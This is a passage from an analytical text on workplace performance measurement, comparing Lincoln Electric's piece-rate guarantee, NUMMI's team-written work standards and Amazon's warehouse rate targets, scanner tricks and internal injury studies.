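Cutting the rate does pay if the employer is about to sell the factory, or if the manager who orders the cut will have moved on before output falls. It also pays if the workers never trusted the employer. They are then already making 20 pieces, so the employer has no cooperation to lose and can profit from a cut whenever somebody reveals that a job can go faster. Trust and distrust both tend to sustain themselves, which helps explain why another company couldn't get Lincoln's results just by announcing its rules.

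Lincoln's promise was public, so if the company cut the rate on one job to save money on one worker, thousands of others could hear about it and slow down. The workers also had a long record to judge the company by. James Lincoln ran it until his death in 1965, and it has paid a bonus every year since 1934. In 1992 it borrowed money to pay its American workers their bonuses. Skipping them would have saved cash, but it would have given workers reason to doubt the rest of the system.

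### The failures abroad

By then, Lincoln's expansion overseas had run into trouble. According to Roberts (1997), in *Lincoln Electric Company in the 1990s*, the company bought firms, entered joint ventures and built plants in quick succession to counter foreign competition and slowing sales growth at home. Top managers assumed that enough people in other countries would take to the system as readily as workers in Cleveland had. They were wrong in several places and had to close some of the facilities.

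Sharplin and colleagues blame the managers' limited international experience, along with differences in law, politics and culture. Colvin reports that the Netherlands restricts performance pay, and that in Venezuela the company can't legally use piecework or discretionary bonuses. But Lincoln could use the system abroad to some extent, since by 1944 it was running plants near Toronto, London and Sydney much as it ran its Cleveland plant.

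The logic of repeated dealings suggests a further reason. The system required workers in a newly acquired factory to reveal how fast they could work before they had ever seen Lincoln keep a promise when it was expensive. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because the company was also expanding too quickly, with inexperienced managers and under unfamiliar laws.

### Selection, pace and a sample of one

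Many people who stayed at Lincoln had gone there looking for hard work and high pay. The accounting clerk had left a job where she was "bored silly". PBS reported in 2011 that workers whose ratings stayed very low for a long time either quit or could lose their jobs. The company also had plenty of applicants. The U.S. Department of Labor found that Lincoln had rejected 5,557 qualified African American applicants for entry-level factory jobs in Cleveland because of a discriminatory hiring process.

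Selection probably explains much of the high output. It explains the lack of soldiering less convincingly, because fast workers also gain by holding back if they expect a rate cut, as they did in Cardella and Depew's experiment. Still, Lincoln may have attracted the sort of people Melville Dalton described as rate-busters.

The pace was hard. Most workers took no coffee breaks, and in the 1940s the Advisory Board banned smoking during working hours. The clerk lost rating points for absences caused by a back problem, so rewarding attendance also meant penalising ill health. Several interviewees said they wouldn't want to work more slowly for less money, but people who would have preferred that had probably left. High pay may have made up for the strain for those who stayed, but it doesn't show how many of them got hurt.

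The company told Colvin that it knew of no other employer that had adopted the full system. Lincoln also introduced the parts over more than forty years, so it's hard to tell which ones mattered. Productivity rose steeply between 1933 and 1943, after the bonus began but before the formal employment guarantee. That suggests this guarantee wasn't essential while orders were plentiful. Lincoln had guaranteed its piece rates since 1914, so that promise can't explain the timing of the rise. Machines and growing demand explain some of Lincoln's success, but one competitor admitted that he made the same products on equivalent machines and earned far smaller profits.

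### What remains

Lincoln Electric, which now employs about 12,000 people worldwide, still had about 3,000 workers in the Cleveland area on piecework in 2023. Its *2025 Annual Report & 2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) describes an employment guarantee for substantially all Cleveland-area employees, covering at least 75% of a standard 40-hour week. The company can end the guarantee at the close of any calendar year with six months' notice. The guarantee doesn't apply when events beyond the company's control seriously restrict its operations.

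The company sets base pay below market and incentive pay above it, so employees have to trust that they will receive the incentive pay. Executives told Colvin that some new recruits doubt they will get a bonus, or don't want to wait until December for it, and leave for jobs with higher base pay. Turnover is still below the industry average but much higher than it used to be. The company has also offered experienced recruits a sign-on bonus for staying through a set period (Lincoln Electric, 2021).

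### The same promise for software

A piece rate that stays the same for years is easy to check. When software computes a new target every day, a worker can't tell whether it rose because the work got easier or because she was quick yesterday. The employer can't sensibly promise to freeze the target, since the work varies from day to day, but it could promise to freeze the formula that sets it.

Suppose software allows a warehouse worker 10 seconds for each item she collects and 1 second for each metre she walks. A batch of 300 items with 3,000 metres of walking then has an allowance of 6,000 seconds, or 100 minutes. She finds a better method and finishes in 80. If the software refits the formula to her times, it will allow only 80 minutes for the next similar batch, and she will learn to hide her improvements. Under a promise like Lincoln's, the allowances per item and per metre would stay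 the same until the employer changed the layout or equipment. The employer could still use her actual speed to predict when orders will be ready, as long as the prediction never became her target.

Workers would need to see the formula and a dated record of every change to it, with the reason for each. The employer could also borrow the old challenge rule and require whoever maintains the formula to spend a day meeting the target it sets. No one appears to have published a trial of such an arrangement.

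A promise not to cut the piece rate would be hardest to believe where most workers leave within months, because the employer then has little future cooperation to lose. Individual targets make the promise even less credible, since a change that only one worker can see won't make anyone else slow down. Such workplaces may need an enforceable contract where Lincoln relied on trust. Fortune reported in 1944 that the union most likely to organise Lincoln's workers, if anyone could, was already writing piece-rate freezes into its contracts with other employers.

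## The NUMMI car plant: assembly workers who timed their own jobs

While management timed the jobs at Lincoln Electric and promised to leave the piece rates alone, assembly workers at New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI), a car plant in Fremont, California, timed one another and wrote their own work standards, which could change whenever someone found a better method. They earned an hourly wage with no individual bonus, so a quicker method could take away their rest but not lower their pay.

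General Motors ran the plant from 1963 to 1982, and Adler (1992), in *The ‘Learning Bureaucracy’*, ranks it among the company's worst for productivity and quality. Officially, its 82 industrial engineers set the work standards. Joel Smith, a regional official of the United Auto Workers (UAW), said that foremen in such plants nodded at the engineer's design and then changed it, and that workers nodded at the foreman and then did the job their own way. Workers hurried to build up a small stock of parts so that they could stop for a cigarette. Strikes and mass sick calls shut the plant four times.

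Toyota and General Motors reopened the plant as a joint venture in 1984. Toyota ran it, and General Motors sold most of the cars. About 85% of the workers hired over the first 20 months came from the old plant, including the entire union leadership, and the UAW still represented them.

### How a team wrote a standard

NUMMI had no industrial engineers to define methods. It organised production workers into teams of five to seven, each led by an hourly worker who was also a union member. Bill Borton, who managed the stamping department, described to Adler how a team set a standard.

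Team members first learned how to analyse a job. They then timed each other with a stopwatch, working at a pace they could sustain, without running between stations. They chose the performance they considered best, broke it into small parts and looked for a better way to do each one. When they had agreed on a method, the team leader compared it with the best from the other shift, because both shifts had to work the same way. The team also had to negotiate with the teams before and after it on the line. It then wrote the method down, and everyone followed it to the second until the next revision. Any member could propose a change, and the team repeated the analysis when a problem came up or the line changed speed.

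The workers who timed the jobs had to do them afterwards, unlike the observers in Frederick Taylor's time studies. Ted Holman, a team leader in the body shop, said that small things such as the height of the stock or the position of a hose could ruin a method that looked good in an office. Even when the teams did the analysis themselves, they didn't catch some silly ideas until someone tried them.

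The teams wrote the method, but management decided how many seconds passed between cars and how many people worked on the line. Suppose a car comes by every 60 seconds and a team's tasks on it add up to 285 seconds. Split evenly among five people, the tasks keep each person busy for 57 seconds. The team then finds improvements that cut the total by 57 seconds, to 228. If the five share the saving, each is busy for about 46 seconds per car. If one of them moves to other work, the remaining four are each busy for 57 seconds, as before.

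These figures are close to the real ones. General Motors had set standards at Fremont to keep an experienced worker busy for about 45 seconds of every minute, and NUMMI's norm was about 57. Yasuhiro Monden, whose production handbook NUMMI's managers relied on, advised against sharing spare time equally because he expected workers to slow down to fill it and then resist the next revision.

Carlos Romero, an assembly worker, kept his spare seconds to himself because, he told Adler, management would only fill them with more work. "I'm no fool," he added. This was the soldiering that Taylor had fought, and it happened at NUMMI even though workers timed their own jobs.

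### The cord that stopped the line

At the big American carmakers, a worker who stopped the line without a very good reason faced discipline, so faulty cars usually continued down the line and were repaired later. NUMMI told workers to pull a cord whenever they saw a quality problem. The team leader came over, and if the two of them couldn't solve it within about a minute, the line stopped.

Gary Convis, the vice-president for manufacturing, estimated that workers in final assembly pulled the cord about 100 times a day and that the line stopped for about 30 minutes a shift, which at one car a minute meant 30 fewer cars. A badly designed job or an ill-fitting part therefore reduced output the same day, which gave managers a stronger reason to fix it than a complaint would have.

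But managers also counted how often workers pulled the cord. Convis treated a gradual decline as a sign of better quality, although the number would also fall if workers became reluctant to pull it. Bob Silva, a team leader and member of the union's opposition group, said that first-level managers ran over to restart the line and sometimes left without asking what was wrong. Adler concluded from later interviews that this problem had been temporary.

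### Before and after

The productivity and reliability figures below come from John Krafcik, a former quality engineer at NUMMI. NUMMI was closely modelled on Toyota's Takaoka plant in Japan.

| | Fremont under General Motors | NUMMI, early years | Takaoka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence | 20–25% | 2.5–4% | – |
| Grievances | Over 700 outstanding at closure | About 30 filed in four years | – |
| Hours of hourly paid labour per car | 38.2 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
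| The same, adjusted for product and equipment | 24.2 | 16.3 | 15.5 |
| *Consumer Reports* reliability index | 2.6–3.0 | 3.6–3.8 | 3.8–4.0 |

Before any adjustment, and with salaried staff included, Fremont used 43.1 hours of labour per car and NUMMI used 20.8. But the old plant built a different car. Adjusting for size, options, welding and rest breaks shrinks the gap in hourly labour from 20.7 hours to 7.9. Harder work could explain much of the remaining gap. Keeping people busy for 57 seconds a minute instead of 45 would by itself cut Fremont's adjusted 24.2 hours to about 19, leaving only about three hours of the gap for better methods and everything else. This calculation is rough, because not everyone worked on the line and the norms may not match what people actually did.

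The grievance figures compare a backlog with a count of new cases, and NUMMI's contract kept disputes over work standards out of the grievance procedure. *Stability and Change at NUMMI* (Adler, Goldoftas and Levine, 1997) gives a higher count of about 50 a year at first, though workers at the old plant had filed that many every two weeks. Absence fell partly because the rules were strict. Three absences in 90 days, for any reason, counted as an offence, and a worker could be fired for four offences in a year. The plant also had no spare workers, so the team leader had to fill in for anyone missing and had less time to help the rest of the team.

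Still, nobody Adler interviewed, including the critics, wanted to go back to the old plant. He spoke to only 16 people, and management reviewed some of the transcripts, but Romero and Silva showed little sign of protecting the company.

### "Management by stress"

Parker and Slaughter (1989) argued that NUMMI ran on what they called "management by stress". They asked readers to imagine a board with a light for each work station, which is green if the worker is keeping up, yellow if he is falling behind, and red if the line has to stop. Managers in a traditional plant want every light green, but under management by stress an all-green board means the plant has more people or time than it needs. Managers then speed up the line or remove a worker until some lights turn yellow, fix those jobs, and tighten the system again.

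On this account, the cord helps management find the capacity that workers used to hide. A worker who can't keep up can pull the cord, which attracts the boss's attention, or drift down the line into a neighbour's space. He can also call the team leader, who is then unavailable to anyone else, or leave the car unfinished, which the next worker will probably report. Parker and Slaughter found that some NUMMI workers came in early or used their breaks to prepare parts, and this unpaid time made the standard look achievable.

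They also doubted that workers really wrote the standards. Most members of the original design teams were engineers, supervisors and leaders chosen by management, and people who joined later had to follow the finished procedure. Some of the workers Adler interviewed gave similar accounts. Silva said a manager had given one team a method from the night shift, where younger workers set a pace that older ones couldn't match. Lamar Huntzinger, an assembly worker, said the standards often left out tasks such as fetching parts or replacing a broken tool.

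Adler's interviews can't settle whether the system would become harsher under pressure, because NUMMI's cars were selling badly at the time. During 1987 management slowed the line from one car every 54 seconds to one every 78 seconds. Silva said the real test would come when demand picked up.

### Injuries in the 1993 model launch

The first serious breakdown came with a new model rather than a rise in demand. When production restarted in August 1992, many parts of the 1993 car did not fit. NUMMI had taken on 36 new suppliers, and some of the design changes Toyota's engineers made in Japan had not reached the American suppliers. Parts that should have snapped into place in 10 seconds took 20 or 30, and workers pushed and wrenched them in.

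Management had also suspended job rotation until everyone had mastered one job, so people strained the same muscles all day. Adler and colleagues describe how the resulting injuries made it harder to resume rotation. When injured workers stayed away, team leaders took their places on the line, and nobody had time to train people for a second job. In the first month, the number of workers missing work because of job-related injury or illness was 12% higher than a year earlier.

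The union called in California's workplace safety agency, Cal-OSHA, which inspected the plant in October and issued two citations for serious violations. NUMMI appealed, and in early 1994 a settlement replaced the citations with an order to improve ergonomics, the fitting of jobs to workers' bodies, through more monitoring, training and staff.

The launch made an older problem worse. For most of 1988 to 1992, NUMMI recorded between 30 and 45 injuries and illnesses a year per 100 workers, with no improvement, while productivity and quality kept rising. The average for car plants of its size in 1992 was 35.2, although NUMMI probably reported its cases more fully than most. The plant had nine safety staff for 3,700 workers. Middle managers were under pressure over quality and productivity, and a safety employee said "they've focused on what they're being pounded on". The cord helped little because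 there is no obvious moment to stop the line when a strain builds up over weeks.

NUMMI reviewed the launch and changed how it ran the next one, for a truck in 1995. The workers who planned the assembly line received extensive ergonomics training, and everyone rotated between at least two jobs from the first vehicle. Continuous inspection and repair was needed for 20 of 784 parts, compared with 70 of 1,000 in the earlier launch. Injuries in the truck area over the first three months were nearly 30% below the previous year's. The planners were also more experienced, so the training and rotation may not explain all of the improvement.

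The 1994 contract added a union representative for ergonomics. But in 1996, when NUMMI was missing its goal for reducing injuries, management hired a consultant to redesign the safety system without consulting the union. According to Ergoweb's *Ergonomics is Important to Auto Workers*, a later contract created a task force of eight full-time union members, paid by the company, to check production jobs for hazards.

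### Joint time study: when the employer keeps the stopwatch

Many unions leave the timing to the employer and check the results, an arrangement often called joint time study. If workers object to the standard the company sets, a steward trained in time study examines the company's measurements and may time the job again. If the two sides still disagree, the union files a grievance, which can go to an outside arbitrator for a binding decision.

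One Canadian clause, collected in Law Insider's *Common use of TIME STANDARDS Clause in Contracts*, bases standards on the "reasonable work capacity of normal operators" and lets the union bring in its own time-study specialist. American car contracts went further. Parker and Slaughter note that these contracts barred management from basing a standard on an exceptionally young or strong worker, and protected anyone working at a normal pace from discipline for falling behind. Work standards were also among the few issues the union could strike over during a contract. At NUMMI, a worker could appeal to a committee of two managers and two union representatives. If union and management still couldn't agree, the UAW's regional director and William Usery, a former Secretary of Labor who advised NUMMI's management, made the final decision.

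A steward can't check a standard without the data behind it. In *Otis Elevator Company*, the US National Labor Relations Board ruled that an employer had to hand over its original time-study data and let the union time the disputed job itself. Teamsters for a Democratic Union's *Fighting Work Performance Harassment and Discipline* tells stewards to ask for the worksheets, the allowances for unavoidable delays and a full description of the working conditions assumed. It recommends asking quickly, because companies often delete computer records after a week.

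Little evidence exists on how often such checks change a standard, and few rulings are published. One reason, according to the proceedings of the National Academy of Arbitrators, is that a clear opinion would have to describe the operation in so much detail that it might reveal trade secrets. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1954) examined about 1,000 decisions from ten years of arbitration at Bethlehem Steel. That number shows that arbitration was used heavily, but not how many standards changed.

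Arbitration can also protect a worker without correcting the target. In April 2026 an arbitrator in British Columbia reduced a warehouse worker's dismissal to a two-day suspension. The worker had more than 30 years' service and had repeatedly missed his productivity targets (Canadian HR Reporter, *Fired over productivity targets, 30-year warehouse worker back at work*). The ruling is better evidence about discipline than about whether unions can change a standard.

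### Authorship, security, union power and engineering

Toyota's engineering probably explains most of the productivity gain. NUMMI used Toyota's production system to build a car that Toyota had designed to be easy to assemble. At Takaoka, team leaders usually did the time analysis without their members, yet the plant was slightly more productive than NUMMI. The workers' standards also depended heavily on engineering. During the 1993 launch, the teams still had the right to time their jobs, but people got hurt when the parts didn't fit.

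The closure of the Fremont plant had frightened many workers, and 40% of those who lost their jobs there were still unemployed at the end of 1983. George Nano, the union's chief negotiator at the plant, disagreed that this fear explained the improvements at NUMMI. He said that plenty of other factories had closed without such improvements afterwards, and that his members would have gone back to their old ways under the old managers. NUMMI also offered job security, promising not to lay anyone off unless its survival was at stake. It kept that promise in 1987 and 1988 by moving surplus workers into training, maintenance and planning for the next model.

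Without that promise, workers would have had little reason to suggest ways to save labour. A suggestion that eliminated one person's work saved the company about $50,000 a year and earned the worker who made it about $70. But Romero had the same promise and still hid his spare seconds. The promise protected his job but, unlike Lincoln Electric's, didn't let him keep what he gained from a better method.

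The union had less power over standards than its counterparts at General Motors because it had given up the right to strike over them. It did win a say in hiring, and workers got some jobs made easier by raising problems in safety meetings. For example, the plant got a robot to install the spare tyre, which had been exhausting work. The local union was slow to act on injuries, and it got results by bringing in a regulator that could issue citations. Adler and colleagues think a more effective local would have raised the problem earlier and more forcefully.

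Having workers write the standards seems to have mattered most for accuracy and acceptance. Borton thought it essential at NUMMI because workers there had a long history of conflict with engineers and supervisors. He estimated that the plant could adjust to a new line speed in four to six weeks, compared with six months to a year where engineers recalculated the jobs and workers assumed that any change was meant to cheat them. This is a manager's estimate, but it fits what both sides said about the old plant, where the official standard often didn't match how anyone did the job.

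## Amazon warehouses: hourly rates, scanning tricks and injuries

In an Amazon warehouse, the scanner that registers each item also records the time, so software can time everyone for the whole shift, whereas a team at NUMMI needed a stopwatch to time a job. Workers log in by scanning the barcode on their badge. Stowers then scan new stock onto the shelves, pickers scan it off when customers order it, and packers scan it into boxes.

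Much of the public evidence on these measurements comes from *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate's Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, which Bernie Sanders then chaired. The staff interviewed 135 workers and collected more than 1,400 documents, photographs and videos from them. The committee had asked workers to come forward, so people with complaints are probably overrepresented. Amazon gave the committee 285 documents, including some of its own research on injuries.

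### Rate, takt time and time off task

A worker's rate is the number of items she handles per hour. Takt time is the average number of seconds between one scan and the next. (In manufacturing, the term means the pace needed to meet demand.) At one warehouse, managers expected stowers to know their targets, which were a rate of 250 items an hour and a takt time of 12 seconds. A stower who scans an item every 12 seconds reaches 250 items in 50 minutes.

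Workers told the Senate HELP Committee that their expected rates were 220 to 350 items an hour for stowing and 350 to 450 for picking in warehouses with robots. The highest rate was 600 an hour, or one package every six seconds, for packers who drop small items into a heat-sealing machine. That is 5,400 packages in a ten-hour shift with an hour of breaks.

Amazon uses "time off task" to measure gaps in a worker's activity. It told the committee that it first counts "unknown idle time", when a worker is logged in but inactive, or is logged out for a total of at least 30 minutes without a valid reason. If unknown idle time adds up to more than an hour in a shift, it becomes time off task. The rule was stricter in 2020, when any unplanned gap of five minutes or more between scans counted as time off task.

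The scanner records gaps in activity but not their causes, so a jammed conveyor, a trip to the toilet and a chat all look the same until somebody enters an explanation. It also misses some jobs, such as restocking a packing station or training a new colleague, which workers or managers have to record by hand. A bar of chocolate and a popcorn machine count equally towards a worker's rate.

### How a low score becomes a warning

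Amazon denies that it has quotas. In 2024 it said that its warehouses had no "fixed quotas", and in a 2020 letter to members of Congress it referred to "target performance expectations". The committee's staff call this a word game. Expected rates are not fixed, since they vary between buildings, jobs and weeks, but they are still targets because workers who miss them risk a warning.

In its reply to the Senate report, Amazon says that it bases expectations on what the team at a site achieves in a given week, adjusted for factors such as the season, so it asks only for what the vast majority have shown they can do. This reasonably answers the charge that the targets are impossible, but it doesn't show that people can keep up the pace for years without getting hurt, because anyone who got hurt and left is no longer in the average. Frederick Taylor's evidence from the Bethlehem yard had the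 same weakness.

The software compares each worker's weekly rate with the rates of others doing the same job in the same building. The slowest 5% may face discipline, which can progress from a written warning to a final warning and then dismissal. Workers can be disciplined this way only after 160 hours in total, and only for weeks when they spend at least five hours on that job. Amazon says it rarely dismisses anyone this way.

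According to an internal document from 2020, the system flagged people in the bottom 5% only if they were also working at half the expected rate or less. In a hypothetical building with 200 pickers and an expected rate of 300 items an hour, only people who picked 150 or fewer an hour could get a warning, and in a good week there might be none. Without that condition, the ten slowest pickers would risk a warning every week, even if the slowest of them picked 290 an hour. The Senate HELP Committee could not establish whether the condition still applies.

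Warnings for idle time work differently, because a manager decides which minutes to excuse. In one record Amazon supplied, a worker with 48 minutes of unknown idle time explained that he had needed the toilet several times. The manager excused 14 minutes for walking there and back in a warehouse of about a million square feet, and gave him a written warning for the other 34.

Taylor's machinists hid how fast they could work, but this arrangement gives Amazon's workers little reason to do so. One picker's output hardly changes a site's average, and a picker who slows down alone risks ending up in the bottom 5%. Slowing down would work only if most of the site's workers did it together. In Cardella and Depew's experiment, people under a similar group rule mostly worked at full speed unless they could talk first, and Amazon's workers have few chances to talk during a shift. The more obvious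 way to stay out of trouble is to make the recorded rate higher than the real one.

### Tricks with the scanner

*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) describes how Amazon warehouse workers game their targets. Over two years, Cheon followed three online communities run by Amazon warehouse workers and interviewed 16 people, most of them in their twenties, from 16 warehouses in 12 states. She did not have access to the warehouses, so the evidence consists of workers' own accounts. These can show what kinds of "tricks" (the workers' own word) exist but not how common they are.

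In some warehouses, the software sends pickers on foot from shelf to shelf, and a route with widely scattered items lowers their rate. A picker with a bad route can try to get a better one by logging out and waiting five minutes, until the software detects that nobody is working on those orders and gives them to someone else. When the picker logs back in, the new route is probably shorter. The shorter route raises the picker's recorded rate, but a colleague now has to walk the long one, and the orders have been delayed by five minutes.

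Another picker had a cart with a laptop and a printer. The software required her to scan each shelf and each item where it was stored, but she printed copies of the barcodes and scanned them while standing in one place, which sharply raised her recorded rate. She saw this as a way to avoid walking back and forth in the order the computer set. If she then collected the goods in a more sensible order, she saved some walking, but until she had collected them, the system listed them as picked while they were still on the shelf.

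Stowers have a similar trick for identical items. Normally, someone with ten copies of a book scans a copy, shelves it, scans the shelf, and starts again with the next one. Instead, the stower can scan one copy and the shelf ten times in a row, then put all ten copies away together. The takt time falls because the software records ten quick stows. All ten books reach the shelf, and handling them together may well be faster. But the stower hasn't scanned each copy, so after a miscount the website will offer a book that isn't there or fail to offer one that is.

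Friends at neighbouring stations also cover for each other. A stower who needs a break asks a colleague to come over after two or three minutes and stow one item with the stower's scanner. The software then records continuous work, so the stower can use the toilet without having to explain it to a manager. The colleague loses about half a minute, and the company loses a little output.

All four tricks make the record look better, but some do more damage than others. The logged-out picker shifts work onto someone else, while the stower with ten books uses a slightly risky shortcut that the company might want to adopt. An auditor who looked only for suspicious scans would treat them alike.

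Managers can change the record too. They have to record the reasons for gaps that the scanner data doesn't explain, and workers rely on them to correct mistakes, such as an hour of work recorded as a break. But managers are also accountable for the building's throughput per hour, which is its total volume divided by its total hours. One worker told Cheon and Erickson that some managers open employees' activity records and recode hours to make this figure look better. If a team handles 9,000 items in 90 hours, its throughput is 100 an hour. If the manager recodes ten of those hours so that they no longer count, the figure rises to 112.5. The team has done the same work, but the manager's superiors now believe it needs fewer hours than it does.

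The toolroom attendants and time clerks in Donald Roy's shop also adjusted records for people they liked. At Amazon, several workers said a good relationship with the manager helped keep their records accurate. Managers can therefore use their discretion to protect a worker from a faulty scanner, hide a bad week or give someone a hard time.

Cheon and Erickson interpret most of the tricks as a game like Burawoy's "making out", in which workers outwit the system but accept its aim of a high rate. Some Amazon workers took pride in a clever trick, which fits the comparison. But Burawoy's operators played for a bonus, while Amazon's workers mostly get nothing for exceeding the expected rate. Amazon's workers also learn their tricks mainly from strangers online, because they seldom exchange tips in person.

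The researchers doubt that Amazon will stop the tricks, because they serve its interest in high productivity. But the tricks seem to raise only recorded productivity. If Amazon bases its expectations on a team's recorded rates, padding them also raises the rate it expects from everyone. And under a rule that singles out the slowest 5%, a picker who escapes by scanning printed barcodes may push an honest colleague into that group.

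### Project Soteria

In March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, Amazon stopped disciplining workers for working too slowly. It also gave them unlimited unpaid time off until May. Injuries in its warehouses fell to 40% below their 2019 level, and the company set up Project Soteria to find out why. The team examined 42 possible causes, using more than four million data points on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks.

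The factors most strongly correlated with injury included the number of orders at a site, the items a worker handled per hour, and the total weight she lifted. In some buildings, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning for low speed. The team suggested that stress and fear of dismissal were the cause. It also estimated that every 15 extra hours of flexible time off reduced the likelihood of a reported injury by 15%.

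These results are suggestive, but each has another possible explanation. A worker may get a speed warning because her back already hurts, in which case the warning didn't cause the injury she reports later. People who have used up their time off may have been in worse health to begin with. So much changed in the spring of 2020 that the fall in injuries is hard to credit to any one policy.

Amazon's leaders refused the team's requests to keep discipline for working too slowly suspended while it continued its research, and to test more generous time off. According to the team's August 2020 report, leaders wanted proposals that would reduce injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity" or on-time delivery. In the same report, the team looked for the highest rate that would keep injuries below a set level, a problem it called the "injury-productivity trade-off".

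The team calculated that pickers' rate could rise from 282 to 341 items an hour with no increase in injuries. But this would require full staffing, more than six times as much additional unpaid time off, and many more disciplinary warnings. The last condition is odd because the team had just linked warnings to injuries. The Senate HELP Committee found no sign that Amazon adopted the plan.

When Amazon resumed disciplining workers for slowness in October 2020, it applied this only to the slowest 3%, as the team had proposed, but it later went back to 5%.

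In 2021 the team tried job rotation at a warehouse in Washington state. Pickers spent at least a quarter of each shift on a different job, and their musculoskeletal disorders (such as muscle strains and joint or back injuries) fell by half. Their average rate dropped from 300 items an hour to 260 at first, but by the end of the trial it was higher than at the start. The trial covered one building for about three months, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Amazon says it has since introduced some job rotation, but the committee could not connect this to the trial.

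### The dispute over cause

In many of Amazon's warehouses, robots carry tall shelving units to pickers and stowers, often one straight after another. In 2022 the project team made its last known and most direct proposal, which was to wait 10 to 15 seconds before sending the next unit. Amazon's head of workplace safety asked a different group, Core AI, to check the analysis. Core AI found no statistically significant effect of speed on injuries. In its data, people who handled 250 items an hour had just over half the injury rate of people who handled 100. It suggested that slower workers might already be more prone to injury, and used the word "frailty".

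Workers who differ in speed may also differ in health, so Core AI was right to check for this problem. But its result doesn't show what would happen if everyone slowed down. Suppose healthy pickers handle 250 items an hour and have a 5% chance of injury in a year, while pickers with sore backs handle 100 and have a 10% chance. If a slower pace cut these risks to 4% and 8%, both groups would be safer, but the faster group would still have the lower injury rate.

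Core AI acknowledged much of this. It could not follow individuals over time, so it could not tell whether people slowed down because they were already hurt. It also had data on actual rates but not expected ones, and it noted that people facing a high target might rush and hurt themselves. Tricks could distort the comparison further, by an unknown amount, because a stower who scans one book ten times has a fast recorded rate without having moved quickly.

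Amazon could have tested whether longer waits reduce injuries by slowing the robots at some stations and comparing injuries there with those at similar stations. Core AI recommended against the proposed trial, and Amazon dropped it. The company instead tested more frequent safety meetings for new workers, which it says reduced their strains and similar injuries.

In its reply, Amazon calls Soteria outdated, inaccurate and never used. The criticism of Soteria's methods has some merit, but it can't explain the decisions made in 2020, because Core AI did its review two years later. A third internal study, also from 2022, found a strong correlation between productivity and injuries in warehouses with robots, but weak or no correlation in several other kinds of building. The study didn't account for possible confounding factors such as how long people had worked there.

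Amazon also won an appeal before a state administrative agency against citations that Washington state's labour department had issued for, among other things, an unsafe pace of work. After six weeks of testimony, a judge threw out the citations in 2024, ruling that the department had not established that the pace was hazardous. Amazon says the ruling survived a further appeal. The ruling carries more weight than either side's press statements because the judge heard both the state's evidence and Amazon's experts, but it does not establish that the pace was safe.

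### Project Elderwand

Another internal study, Project Elderwand, estimated how many times a picker could repeat the same movement before the strain on the lower back became excessive. Around 2021 it put the upper limit at 1,940 items in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour after breaks. Pickers in warehouses with robots averaged 2,398 items a shift and could exceed 3,000 at some sites.

The project estimated that enforcing the limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1%. Picks would fall by the same percentage, from 2,398 to 1,940, so the estimate seems to assume that risk falls in proportion to repetitions. The project also estimated that each additional 100 items per shift raises the risk of injury by 0.7% to 0.9%, which implies that cutting 458 items would reduce the risk by only 3% to 4%. The two estimates may refer to different kinds of injury, but they leave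 the benefit of the limit very uncertain.

To enforce the limit, the team wanted to adapt software that already suggested 30-second pauses for stretching or breathing exercises. The new version would stop giving work to anyone who was going too fast and tell them to rest. The team feared disruption if 25 sites adopted this at once, so it proposed a small preliminary trial to test the effect on operations. The team said in advance that the trial would be too small to measure any effect on injuries.

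Amazon says the trial showed that the intervention was ineffective. But one of the company's witnesses testified that the software sampled people's work in a way that could not enforce the upper limit, so the trial provides very little evidence about the limit itself. Amazon could have lowered expected rates instead, but it chose other measures, such as directing workers to shelves between shoulder and mid-thigh height.

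### Whether injuries fell as speed rose

Amazon's broadest argument is that its warehouses became faster and safer at the same time. It reports that its US recordable injury rate, which covers injuries that need more than first aid, fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023 while deliveries sped up. It attributes the faster deliveries to storing goods closer to customers and removing steps in between. If that is right, delivery speed is a poor measure of how fast warehouse workers were working. Amazon's reply gives no figures for items handled per hour, which is the pace in dispute.

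The table gives recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers, as calculated or compiled by the Senate HELP Committee.

| Year | Amazon warehouses | All US warehouses with at least 1,000 employees |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.01 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 6.59 | 5.5 |
| 2021 | 7.64 | 6.7 |
| 2022 | 6.97 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | 6.54 | 5.4 |

How much Amazon's injury rate has fallen depends heavily on the starting year. The rate fell by 27% from 2019 to 2023, but by less than 1% from 2020 to 2023. It was also 24% higher in 2019 than in 2017, so the 2023 rate was only about 10% below the 2017 rate. The rate rose in 2021 after Amazon resumed disciplining workers for being too slow, as Soteria's findings would predict, but many other things also changed as the first pandemic year ended.

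Amazon prefers to compare its injury rate with that of large warehouses because its own average about 1,400 employees, but it employs nearly 80% of the people who work in warehouses of that size, so it is largely comparing itself with itself. Its injury rate was nearly double that of all other companies' warehouses in each year from 2017 to 2023. Some of that difference could come from the kind of work or from how carefully companies record injuries. Amazon also points to its delivery operations, where it recorded 6.3 injuries per 100 workers in 2023, compared with an industry average of 9.7.

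Newer figures show more improvement, but not enough to meet Amazon's 2021 promise to halve its injury rate by 2025. *Failure to Deliver* (2025), from the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labour unions, found that the American rate in 2024 was still more than 80% above that goal. It also found that 38% of Amazon's workers were in buildings where the rate had risen since 2023. Amazon's most recent figures show a 43% fall in recordable injuries worldwide between 2019, the peak year, and 2025. These figures don't contradict the coalition's, because they cover all countries and start from the peak.

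The same company figures show a 70% fall in injuries that cause people to miss work. An employer can lower this number by preventing injuries or by giving injured workers lighter duties instead of sending them home. The Nation (2024) reported that 5.1 of every 100 Amazon workers had injuries that led to a transfer or lighter duties, compared with 1.6 at other companies' warehouses. Lighter duties may help workers who would otherwise lose pay, but those workers are still injured. An Amazon representative replied that the categories are subjective and that competitors use different codes.

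Recorded injury rates are proxies too, and managers have reasons to keep them low. The Senate HELP Committee accuses Amazon's first-aid centres of delaying referrals to doctors, which could keep an injury off the record. Amazon denies this and says a federal investigation of its record-keeping found only small clerical errors.

### A badly chosen number or a conflict of interest

The term "objective misspecification" may make all of this sound like a mistake. A critic could answer that the goal was specified perfectly well for Amazon, which wanted fast, cheap handling of goods and got it, while workers hurt their backs.

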